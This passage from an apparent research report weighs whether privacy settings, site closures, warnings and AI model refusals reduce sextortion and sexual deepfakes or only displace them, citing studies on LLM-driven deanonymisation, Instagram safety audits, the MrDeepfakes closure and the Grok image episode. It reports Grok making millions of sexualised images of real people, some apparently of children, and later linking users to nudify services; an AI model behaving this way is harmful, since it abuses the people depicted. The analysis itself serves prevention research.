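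Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, the cost would have been $20 per employee, and an attacker would have had to make the full $3,000 from the one affair to break even. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues therefore judged some of their attacks too expensive for wide use, but they expected prices to fall. Prices had already fallen for simpler tasks. A small model found passwords in the same emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

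In this attack, the offender has already broken into the victim's computer or email, so a private Instagram account would not help, and the offender would not need a fake picture.

Identifying people who post under a false name has also become cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and asked an AI agent to identify each person by searching the web. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but finished in minutes what could take a person hours.

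Most people who use a false name would be harder to find than these users, who had been willing to identify themselves in public. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. Allowing for failures, each correct identification on Hacker News cost between about $1.50 and $6. An extortionist who expects to earn $2 from each contact would often lose money at that price, and can choose from plenty of people who use their real names. A stalker looking for one woman's anonymous account would hardly notice $6. Cheaper identification may therefore help offenders most when they want a particular person, and the economics of mass attacks offers little reassurance about such offenders. A false name now gives less protection to someone who advertises sex work.

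Other costs have not fallen as much. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) report in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* that romance scammers in South-East Asia often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile. If a platform bans such a profile after it has been used to message 100 people, each contact costs $0.70 to $1, hundreds of times the cost of writing the message. Sextortionists may well pay less for accounts. But at a similar price, a quick ban could raise the cost of each contact back to a level at which hardening makes extortion unprofitable. Platform friction and privacy lockdown would then work better together than either would alone, because friction raises the cost of each contact and lockdown reduces the money it brings in.

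### Who is diverted when everyone gets a message?

Protecting one target diverts an offender to another only if the offender is short of something, usually time. If AI lets an extortionist message everyone, the seventeen-year-old who makes an account private does not divert the threat to a classmate, who would have received one anyway. But the private account also deters the extortionist less, because he can tolerate a very low success rate. Both points are inferences from the models, and nobody appears to have tested them on sextortion.

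When extortionists can easily contact many people, harm can increase even if fewer people pay. If an extortionist writes to 1,000 people and five pay, many of the other 995 may still spend days afraid that a fake nude will reach their families. Total victimisation should include them, even though they paid nothing.

The extortionist may still be short of time later, when bargaining with the people who reply. Suppose 100 frightened people answer in a week and the extortionist has time to pressure 20. If privacy settings had kept 30 of the 100 out of reach, 70 would have answered, and the extortionist would still have pressured 20. The settings would have changed who those 20 were without reducing their number. To reduce the number, hardening would have to leave fewer than 20 usable replies or use up the extortionist's time. Herley suggests using up attackers' time with decoy targets that look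 profitable but only waste their effort.

If AI also handled the bargaining, the extortionist could pressure all 100 people. There would be far more victims, but each person the extortionist couldn't reach would now reduce the total by one. Displacement could therefore become a weaker objection to privacy settings.

The best evidence on how much of this work still needs people comes from romance scams, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's trust before steering them to a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact and built trust, mostly by following scripts. The remaining 13% included the managers who extracted the money and arranged to launder it.

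AI had made this scripted work faster but had not replaced the workers. All 34 insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues about AI from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Senior staff took over once a victim was ready to invest, since a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. The gangs were also clearly short of time. Workers questioned people about their jobs, families and investments early on, and dropped those who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

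Sextortion may be easier to automate because it can be over within hours, the sums are smaller, and a gang has less to lose if a machine mishandles one victim. Models have also become cheaper since those interviews. Collecting the money may still be difficult, as it has been in bank fraud. Herley notes that thieves can steal passwords in bulk but need a supply of people to pass the money on, because banks reverse suspicious transfers. Extortionists who accept gift cards avoid part of this problem. Fear of prison probably does very little to limit them. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report*, which covers 127 adult victims, only one offender went to prison.

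If extortionists still spend most of their time bargaining, making accounts private will mainly change who the victims are, as long as enough other people remain within reach. Wasting extortionists' time or stopping payments should then do more to reduce total harm.

### What a private account keeps from an offender

An extortionist with generative AI needs only a public photo and a way to reach the victim, as Wyss and colleagues explain, though a friend list makes the threat more credible. In the cases the Revenge Porn Helpline describes, offenders copy the friend list while they are still flirting, before they record the victim on a sexual video call, so hiding the list once the threat arrives does not help.

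Instagram's teen accounts, which Meta introduced in September 2024, are private by default and can receive messages only from people the teenager follows or is otherwise connected to. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Instagram separately hides follower lists from accounts that look like scammers.

The main gap is the follow request. A stranger whose account has not aroused suspicion can still ask to follow a teenager, and Meta acknowledges that the teenager may accept and follow back. The stranger can then see the photos and the lists and send messages. Most of the protection therefore depends on how the teenager responds to one request, which may appear to come from a friendly girl of the same age, and on Meta recognising the scammer before they see the lists.

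Instagram gives older teenagers less protection. According to *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay and its partners, Meta made all accounts private for under-16s but only new accounts for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can also make their accounts public without asking a parent. A seventeen-year-old who already had a public account could therefore have kept it public. The researchers found that Instagram did not warn teenagers about the risks when they made an account public.

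A woman's former partner may already be an approved follower of her Instagram account. She can remove and block him, but he can open another account. Instagram's tool for blocking a person's other accounts did not work when Fairplay's researchers tried it.

People who disclose more personal information seem to suffer more abuse. *Cybercrime Victimization Among Young Adult Males Aged 18–20* (2026) cites a study of people aged 18 to 25 in which those who disclosed it publicly were more likely to experience stalking, bullying and obscene messages. But they may also have spent more time online or talked to more strangers, which could explain the difference. Even if privacy protected the others, the study could not show whether offenders gave up or targeted somebody else.

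### Tests of Instagram's protections

The independent tests so far have checked whether safety features work, but not whether they reduce the number of victims. For Fairplay's report, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and university researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features in 2025, using fake accounts for teenagers, parents and adults who wanted to reach teenagers. Eight worked fully, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Of the 24 features meant to prevent unwanted contact and bullying, 13 failed.

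One of these failures would have been very useful to an extortionist. In March 2025, adults could still message teenagers who did not follow them, four years after Meta announced it would stop this. When the researchers tried again in June and July, Meta had fixed the problem. But Instagram still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and those adults could then message any teenager who followed them.

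Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent. Fairplay campaigns for laws that would regulate the company. The overall score is weak evidence about sextortion because many of the features concern screen time or disturbing content. The researchers also gave full marks only to features that teenagers did not have to find and turn on themselves. The tests of messaging are more informative because they showed whether an adult account could reach a teenager.

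*Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a later audit of four platforms, found similar problems. The Social Science Research Council's notice of the audit reports that 51 of 86 child safety features failed. Northeastern University reports that 20 of 29 failed on Instagram and 8 of 11 on Snapchat. One of the three situations tested was an adult with bad intentions trying to get past a teenager's protections, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*. On Snapchat, adults could find and message teenagers without restriction. An extortionist blocked on Instagram could therefore look for teenagers on Snapchat, but the audit did not examine whether any do.

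The researchers also counted a feature as a failure if a child was unlikely to find it in the settings, so some of the 51 may have worked for anyone who turned them on. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed the findings.

The London School of Economics reports in *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. If so, an extortionist who finds one child protected has more unprotected children to try instead.

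No independent study has measured whether Instagram's teen accounts or hidden follower lists reduce sextortion, either among the teenagers who have them or overall. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found a general lack of evidence that platforms' safety features reduce risk in use. The case for using stricter privacy settings against extortionists is therefore based on a plausible account of what extortionists need and on tests showing that some of the barriers work.

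Fairplay argues that Meta could easily measure the effect and publish the results. It wants the company to disclose how often teenagers report unwanted contact and why they block people. To detect displacement, Meta would also have to publish these figures for adults and for teenagers who have made their accounts public, because an extortionist would most easily turn to them next.

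## Do offenders give up or move when a site is closed or made harder to use?

When a website closes, researchers can count what people post on its rivals, whereas outsiders cannot see which people Instagram's settings turn away. The most useful case for sexual deepfakes is MrDeepfakes, a large site that closed in May 2025. People then posted more deepfakes on other sites, but the closure may explain only a small part of the increase.

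Reddit's decision to ban r/deepfakes, a forum for sexual fakes, under public pressure in February 2018 led to the creation of MrDeepfakes. The new site opened a week later, and many of the forum's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It hosted finished fakes and let their makers talk to each other. Those members had not given up, though others may have quit without being counted.

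Seven years later, on 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump had already said he would sign it, and it became law on 19 May, giving platforms a year to set up their removal systems. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, a week after the vote. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn, but nobody has confirmed that the vote was the reason.

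### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the anonymous message board 4chan. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the closure, because a simple before-and-after count would be misleading if a site was already growing. The estimate is built from activity that the closure should not have affected. For Website A, they used about thirty other subforums, for material such as pictures from Instagram or OnlyFans. A program finds the weighted average of these subforums that most closely matches posting in the fakes subforum before the closure.

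Suppose 60% of one subforum's weekly posts plus 40% of another's closely matches the fakes subforum's weekly count, about 1,000 posts, for six months. If the same mixture gives 1,100 posts for a week in June and the fakes subforum gets 1,500, the estimated effect for that week is 400 posts. A busy summer across the whole site would raise both figures, so it would not look like an effect.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the House vote and the closure as one event, starting on 28 April. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other subforums as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked the subforums by how sharply each departed from its control after that date.

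| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
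| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

A given subforum would rank first of 27 by chance about 4% of the time. The two Website B categories that ranked in the middle did not change significantly. 4chan had so few comparable boards that even a first-place ranking would occur by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

Over the study, Website A's fakes subforum averaged around 1,500 posts a week, Website B's AI category around 900, and 4chan's request board around 10,000. Relative to these averages, the increases were therefore large on Website A and 4chan but modest on Website B.

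### Did the closure cause the rise?

The timing of the rise in posting on Website A doesn't fit the closure well. Posting began to rise above its control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, and users had no obvious way of knowing that it would close. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date back to 16 March, the weekly gap hardly changed, at 763 posts, but the break from the earlier pattern became much sharper. This suggests that whatever caused the rise happened in March.

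Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro offer two explanations. Users may have been anticipating the American law, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which gave sites until 16 March to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. Either law could have displaced people to Website A from more cautious sites rather than from MrDeepfakes. As far as the researchers know, Website A does not act on removal requests.

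On Website B, new contributors arrived straight after the closure, but posts in the AI category dipped slightly until mid-June before climbing. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote, so its boards were still recovering when the comparison began. If people who wanted fakes returned to 4chan faster than people who wanted other pornography, the difference would look like an effect of the Act.

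The controls, which are other kinds of pornography, also reflect how busy a site was but not how quickly AI image tools were improving. A cheaper or better tool released that spring would have led people to post more fakes but not more Instagram pictures, and the extra fakes would have appeared in a synthetic control estimate as an effect of the vote and the closure.

It is also unclear how many posts on Website B show real people, because the AI tag covers anything made with an AI tool, which could include pictures of women who do not exist. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags more clearly concern real people, and those are the two categories that did not change significantly. Users may also have changed how they tagged their pictures.

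There is less doubt about 4chan. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from threads on the request board, and 86% asked for sexual fakes. Most of the intended victims seemed to be private individuals, often girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. But the rise of 3,294 posts a week includes replies. At about 12 posts per thread, that is around 280 extra threads a week, perhaps 240 of them requests for fakes.

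### Migration or growth

The size of the rise is a further reason to doubt that it was mostly migration. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained an extra 737 a week. For migration to explain that, every former contributor would have had to move there and post more than five times as often as before. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, Website A's extra posts came to about 17,000, more than a third of all the posts MrDeepfakes had received since 2018.

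The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last years than its average suggests, and some people who had only watched fakes there may have begun posting or requesting them elsewhere. The sites' counts also measure different things, since one post may contain a single video or a thousand pictures. Even so, much of the rise must come from people making more fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also see growth in their data, but conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from site to site.

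The study's figures do not subtract the posts that stopped when MrDeepfakes closed, so they do not give the change in the total number of posts. Suppose the closure ended 134 posts a week. The data would then fit a fall, no change or a rise in the total. The total fell by 134 posts a week if the closure caused none of the rise on Website A, and stayed the same if it caused 18% of the rise. It rose by about 600 a week if the closure caused all of the rise, perhaps because news of it drew in people who had never visited MrDeepfakes.

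The closure also removed the fakes already on the site, which helped the people in them unless someone posted copies elsewhere. A count of new posts doesn't measure this benefit or how many people see each fake, which matters a great deal to the person depicted.

The study is better evidence against a large deterrent effect. If the Act and the closure had deterred many people from making fakes, posting on the three sites should have dropped below the controls, but it did so only in the "Celebrities" category on Website B.

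### Six weeks of relief from attacks for hire

Researchers have had better data on attack-for-hire sites, where they can count attacks as well as visits. These sites let customers flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working, which is known as a DDoS attack. Like nudify sites, they are cheap and require no technical skill; a subscription is a few dollars a month. Teenagers use them to knock rivals out of online games or disrupt school exams.

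On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the results with four separate counts of attacks. They also recorded visits to the seized addresses, which the police redirected to a page the researchers ran.

Twenty-five of the 48 seized services came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new addresses drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40% and recovered within about six weeks, apparently because smaller services had set up in the meantime. Fewer visits to a service that police have closed, or to a nudify site, therefore do not necessarily mean less abuse.

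In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 services, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks barely changed.

The police may have caused only part of the fall in the first winter. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four counts also fell significantly in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Taking the figures at face value, a 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents as many attacks as normally occur in 1.8 weeks, or about 3.5% of a year's total. If closing a nudify site had the same effect, it would spare some people permanently, unless offenders waited and made the same fakes later.

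Of about 653,000 internet addresses that visited a seized site, a quarter visited more than one, so many customers evidently knew of alternatives. The other three-quarters may have given up or gone straight to a service that the police had not seized.

Vu and colleagues suggest that closures may drive out only people who are weakly committed to the business. That would explain why the second round had so little effect, since those who had stayed through the first were more determined. At least two operators gave up after the first round and offered their web addresses and software for sale or looked for freelance work. By the same reasoning, closures may work somewhat better against sexual fakes, because simple AI tools keep attracting casual users whom a closure might still put off.

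Other closures have had similarly disappointing results. In late 2022, several technology companies tried to force Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, offline, but Vu and colleagues note that it recovered after a few months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also discuss the 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks of the vote in Congress, much as MrDeepfakes did in 2025. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased at foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

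Sex workers had an income to protect, so they had a stronger reason to find another site than someone who shares fakes for fun. Their customers also had good reason to follow them. Still, the case shows that a trade can move quickly when foreign sites offer the same service and require no new skills.

Banning a forum can improve the site that hosted it, even if the banned group moves elsewhere. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found less activity and less abusive language on some platforms after bans, while other studies found that the banned groups carried on elsewhere, often where fewer outsiders could see them. A woman whose colleagues all use Reddit may be better off if a fake of her is on an obscure forum than on Reddit, but she may also find it harder to discover the fake and have it removed.

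### Adverts that reach people before they choose a site

Warnings can reach people who are still looking for a service, whereas closures affect those who have already found one. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that were shown to people in Britain who searched for terms such as "booter services" (attack-for-hire sites). The adverts said that such attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and the number of attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped.

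This outcome looks better than that of the much larger police operation in 2022, plausibly because someone who is merely curious about an attack has no favourite site to replace, so a warning may be enough to stop them. The original evaluators thought the adverts had mainly dissuaded new users. However, the result comes from a single country, where something else could have slowed the growth in attacks during those months.

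Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied later campaigns by comparing six European countries where police ran adverts in 2021 and 2022 with six similar countries where they did not. They found mixed results and concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

The study may have missed a modest effect because it counted attacks on each country, and many of those come from abroad. In records from one attack-for-hire service, 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If Dutch adverts had persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by only about 10%. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early because of an alleged breach of its advertising rules.

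Experiments with warnings on websites have produced mixed results too. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite one in which some warning banners halved visits to a pornography site that advertised "barely legal" material. In other experiments, banners did not stop hackers from breaking into computers, although they seemed to shorten the break-ins. Critics pointed out that many of those hackers may have been automated programs, which a message cannot deter.

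The pornography experiment is the closest to a warning about sexual fakes, because the visitors were ordinary internet users who had not yet done anything irreversible. The site got half as many visits, but some of the people who stayed away may have looked for similar material elsewhere rather than giving up.

Someone looking for a nudify tool seems to face few such obstacles. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a letter complaining that searches for terms such as "undress apps" showed no warnings and led straight to the tools, or to lists of the best ones. By contrast, attack-for-hire services have almost disappeared from search results, and the National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in 2024. Apple and Google have removed dozens of nudify apps from their stores, but only after press coverage.

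Blocking payments can also reduce a trade without ending it. When PayPal closed accounts linked to attack-for-hire services, the services' revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. Blocking payments would not affect the requests on 4chan, where people make fakes for strangers for free.

Limits on messages, unlike warnings, restrict people who have already decided to offend. If a platform let new accounts write to only 20 strangers a day, an extortionist who wanted to reach 200 a day would need ten accounts. The extortionist might pay for them, write to fewer people or switch to another app, depending on the price of accounts and how strict the other apps are. Experiments with warnings can't show which would happen, because they test whether people change their minds, not how they respond when offending becomes more expensive.

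### Making the next site look risky

Police can also exploit displacement. When they seized AlphaBay, an illegal online market, many of its customers moved to a rival called Hansa. Dutch police were secretly monitoring Hansa, so they got information from every customer who moved there.

The National Crime Agency tried something similar around the December 2022 seizures, but its main aim was to make customers distrust the market. It set up fake attack-for-hire sites and showed a warning to anyone who registered. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency planned to contact the British users and pass information about the others to police abroad. The agency revealed the operation in March 2023 so that anyone choosing a new service would know it might be run by the police.

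Vu and colleagues counted only 7,001 visits to the decoys over two months, and most of the interest faded within about a week. But the decoys led some users of a hacking forum to warn others to stay away from attack-for-hire sites altogether. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on the forum than researchers had found five years earlier, although the decoys were only one of several possible reasons.

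In Cornish and Clarke's terms, a decoy site makes the substitutes less attractive, so it should discourage customers from moving to another site as well as from using the original. Decoys would suit nudify sites in one respect, because customers have to trust a stranger with a photo and often a payment. A boy who would otherwise try a second site might hesitate if he had heard that the police ran some of them. Decoys would not work for software that he can run on his own computer.

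### The TAKE IT DOWN Act since May 2026

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end in September 2025, so they could test only the effects of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's announcement and its first months as a criminal law. The duty on platforms to remove images began on 19 May 2026. It covers the reported image and known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), the American consumer regulator. The Record put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. Before the duty began, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X. It also sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools.

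The duty will probably make the most difference on platforms that already cooperate. Website B generally seems to comply with removal requests, while Website A has no formal way to make one and appears to have its infrastructure in Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request, and other users may have saved the picture by then. If the duty displaces fakes, posting should fall on sites like Website B and rise on sites like Website A. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2025 study with newer data.

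Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal part of the Act. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, a May 2026 announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes two men who allegedly posted more than 470 albums of fakes between them after the Act became law. The albums showed about 140 women, some of them not public figures. If the allegations are true, the law did not deter these two men. But anyone it persuaded to stop would not appear in a criminal case.

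In June 2026, U.S. authorities seized web addresses under the Act for the first time, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for New Jersey. French police arrested a man in Nice at about the same time. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that he was accused of being an administrator of the site, which had 200,000 user accounts and images of 14,000 people. The site had stayed online for more than a year after the Act became law.

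Unlike the MrDeepfakes closure, this one came with an arrest. An administrator in custody cannot register a new address the same afternoon, as some attack-for-hire operators did. Users can still move to another site, and the announcements contain no figures on whether they have.

The first person convicted under the Act, a man from Ohio, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. Its length is a poor guide to the Act's own penalties, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, as Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The two men in the New York case face up to two years each under the Act. The Ohio man kept harassing his victims after police first charged and released him. He had several accounts on a Dutch-based site that the authorities took offline in May 2026, but closing it earlier would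 not have stopped him from threatening one woman and her mother by call and text.

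## Do refusals by mainstream AI models stop abuse or send it to other tools?

Within about two weeks in January 2026, the chatbot Grok went from undressing people in photos on request to refusing most such requests on X. The episode is the best available test of model refusal because Grok posted its pictures in public, where outsiders could count them. The number of sexualised pictures on X fell steeply, but it is much harder to establish what the people who had asked for them did next.

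### From free editing to a block

xAI, the company that develops Grok and owns X, added an adult-content option to Grok's separate website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European non-profit. In December xAI brought image editing to X, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou note in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). Any user could now reply to somebody's photo with a request, and Grok posted the edited picture in the same thread. Requests to undress women increased during the month. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

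X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing for any user. X also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal, as Kapoor reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Neither measure covered Grok's own app or website.

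### How many pictures there were

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the pictures that Grok posted on X in the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed pictures an hour, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for such pictures "averaged 79", but it isn't clear whether that is the figure for each site or for all five. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure, which would mean X was producing 85 times as many as the five sites together. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's X may have become the leading platform for non-consensual deepfakes* seems to treat it as the figure for each site, which would mean X was producing 17 times as many as the five together.

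The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 Grok pictures from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, or 11,400 an hour. It estimated that more than 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised pictures of women, and their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million in nine days, or 8,300 an hour.

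None of these is a count of NSII. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, with or without their consent. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, noted in *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* that a sizable part of what was visible by then came from adult performers, who were asking Grok to undress their own photos to attract attention.

Women who had not consented could do little to protect themselves. One costume performer told Bloomberg that she had blocked Grok and posted a notice refusing consent, but neither worked. She could not leave X because her work depended on it, so only xAI could have protected her.

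### What happened on X afterwards

In late December, about half of the Grok pictures that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, less than 10% did. Most of this drop must have come before X announced its block, so xAI may have introduced some safeguards earlier without announcing them. Paying users may also have asked for different pictures.

The number of such pictures probably fell even more than their share. Verified users, who pay for their status, made 22% of Grok's pictures before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, there would now be 22 pictures for every 100 made before the limit. About two of them would show people in minimal attire, down from about 50, a fall of 96%. The real fall was smaller if people subscribed to keep using the feature.

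Demand also fell. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, so some people were still asking two months after the block.

Grok also still complied with some requests for sexualised pictures of real people. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok made a picture. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and a researcher checked every flagged case. In 1,526 of the analysed conversations, or 3.05%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the photo.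 Excluding those 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

About 86% of the abusive conversations had a single target, and 81% of the targets looked feminine. Content creators made up 25% of targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%, but the AI model that assigned these categories classified only 52% of targets correctly in a sample the researchers checked. It most often confused private individuals with content creators or "other". Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher.

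### Why the figures do not form a series

Putting these studies in date order does not establish that abuse on X fell from 65% of pictures to 3%, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | Pictures of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% |
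| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 5 to 6 Jan | Suggestive or undressed pictures | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 Jan | Pictures of people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | Conversations with a request for NSII that Grok met | 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures use the same definition. The four studies from around New Year disagree by a factor of two even though they cover nearly the same days. The Center would count a picture of an invented woman in a bikini as sexualised, but Fontana and colleagues would not count it as NSII because they required a real person and an explicit request. With this stricter test, they would have found a share well below 65% in early January, though nobody knows how far below. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether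 NSII had risen or fallen.

They analysed only conversations in which Grok made a picture, which leaves out requests it refused. Their 3% therefore also doesn't show how often Grok complied with abusive requests.

### Did ease and publicity create the abuse?

If Grok gave people an opportunity they would not otherwise have looked for, taking it away should have prevented most of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues describe how an offender used to have to find a tool, get a photo, make the fake in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with one reply. The number of people who wanted to humiliate women cannot have grown fourteenfold over New Year, but doing so had become much easier and the site's owner had made a joke of it.

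Price supports this explanation. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an X subscriber who had been paying $8 a month. Nudify sites generally give new users one to five free pictures, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and charge little after that. Anyone who only wanted a picture could already have gotten one from these sites. Grok added convenience and an audience, and a nudify site is a poor substitute for someone who wants the target and her followers to see the result.

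*Grok’d*, by CIR, a British group that investigates online abuse, makes a related argument. It notes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool had been far less visible than abuse of Grok, which suggests that even basic safeguards work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those tools normally show a picture only to the person who asked for it, so abuse would be hard to see even if it were common. Journalists have found some cases of abuse on those tools.

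Interest in making these requests may also have been fading by itself. Indicator predicted in early January that they would probably "peter out", and by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's count, most of them came before 12 January, two days before X announced the block. If people had got bored, the refusals caused less of the fall, but there would also be little displacement, because bored users do not look for another tool.

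### Or did the users move?

Users blocked on X could most easily move to Grok's own app or website, which offered much the same tool without the new restrictions. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from there after the block, on 19 January according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and some showed deepfakes of politicians. These explicit pictures were worse than most of what Grok had posted on X.

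This proves that an alternative existed, but it doesn't prove that anyone moved to it. The adult option had been available since August, and AI Forensics had already reported explicit pictures from the website on 7 January, before either restriction. AI Forensics has no earlier count to compare with the 2,000 conversations, and many of the people in them may be invented. Web traffic doesn't settle whether users moved. Grok's share of visits to AI chatbots rose from 2.4% in October to 3.5% in January, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war* shows a steady climb over those months rather than a jump after the restrictions.

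xAI later closed much of this route. When the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps later in 2026, both refused to undress women in uploaded photos. However, Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* also describes another developer's app that used Grok to make its pictures and readily produced a topless one. The developer had not known that this was possible and tightened the app's settings. A company that sells access to its model therefore has to make sure that the model refuses in other people's products as well as its own.

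There is some direct evidence of users looking for other tools. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a March 2026 report for the research company Graphika, found X users asking Grok which app had made a particular fake, or which app was best at making them. Grok named nudify services and linked to them. Patane gives no total and could not tell whether these users wanted a tool or were trying to advertise one. By contrast, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of nudify apps, all six refused.

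### If one user in twenty had moved

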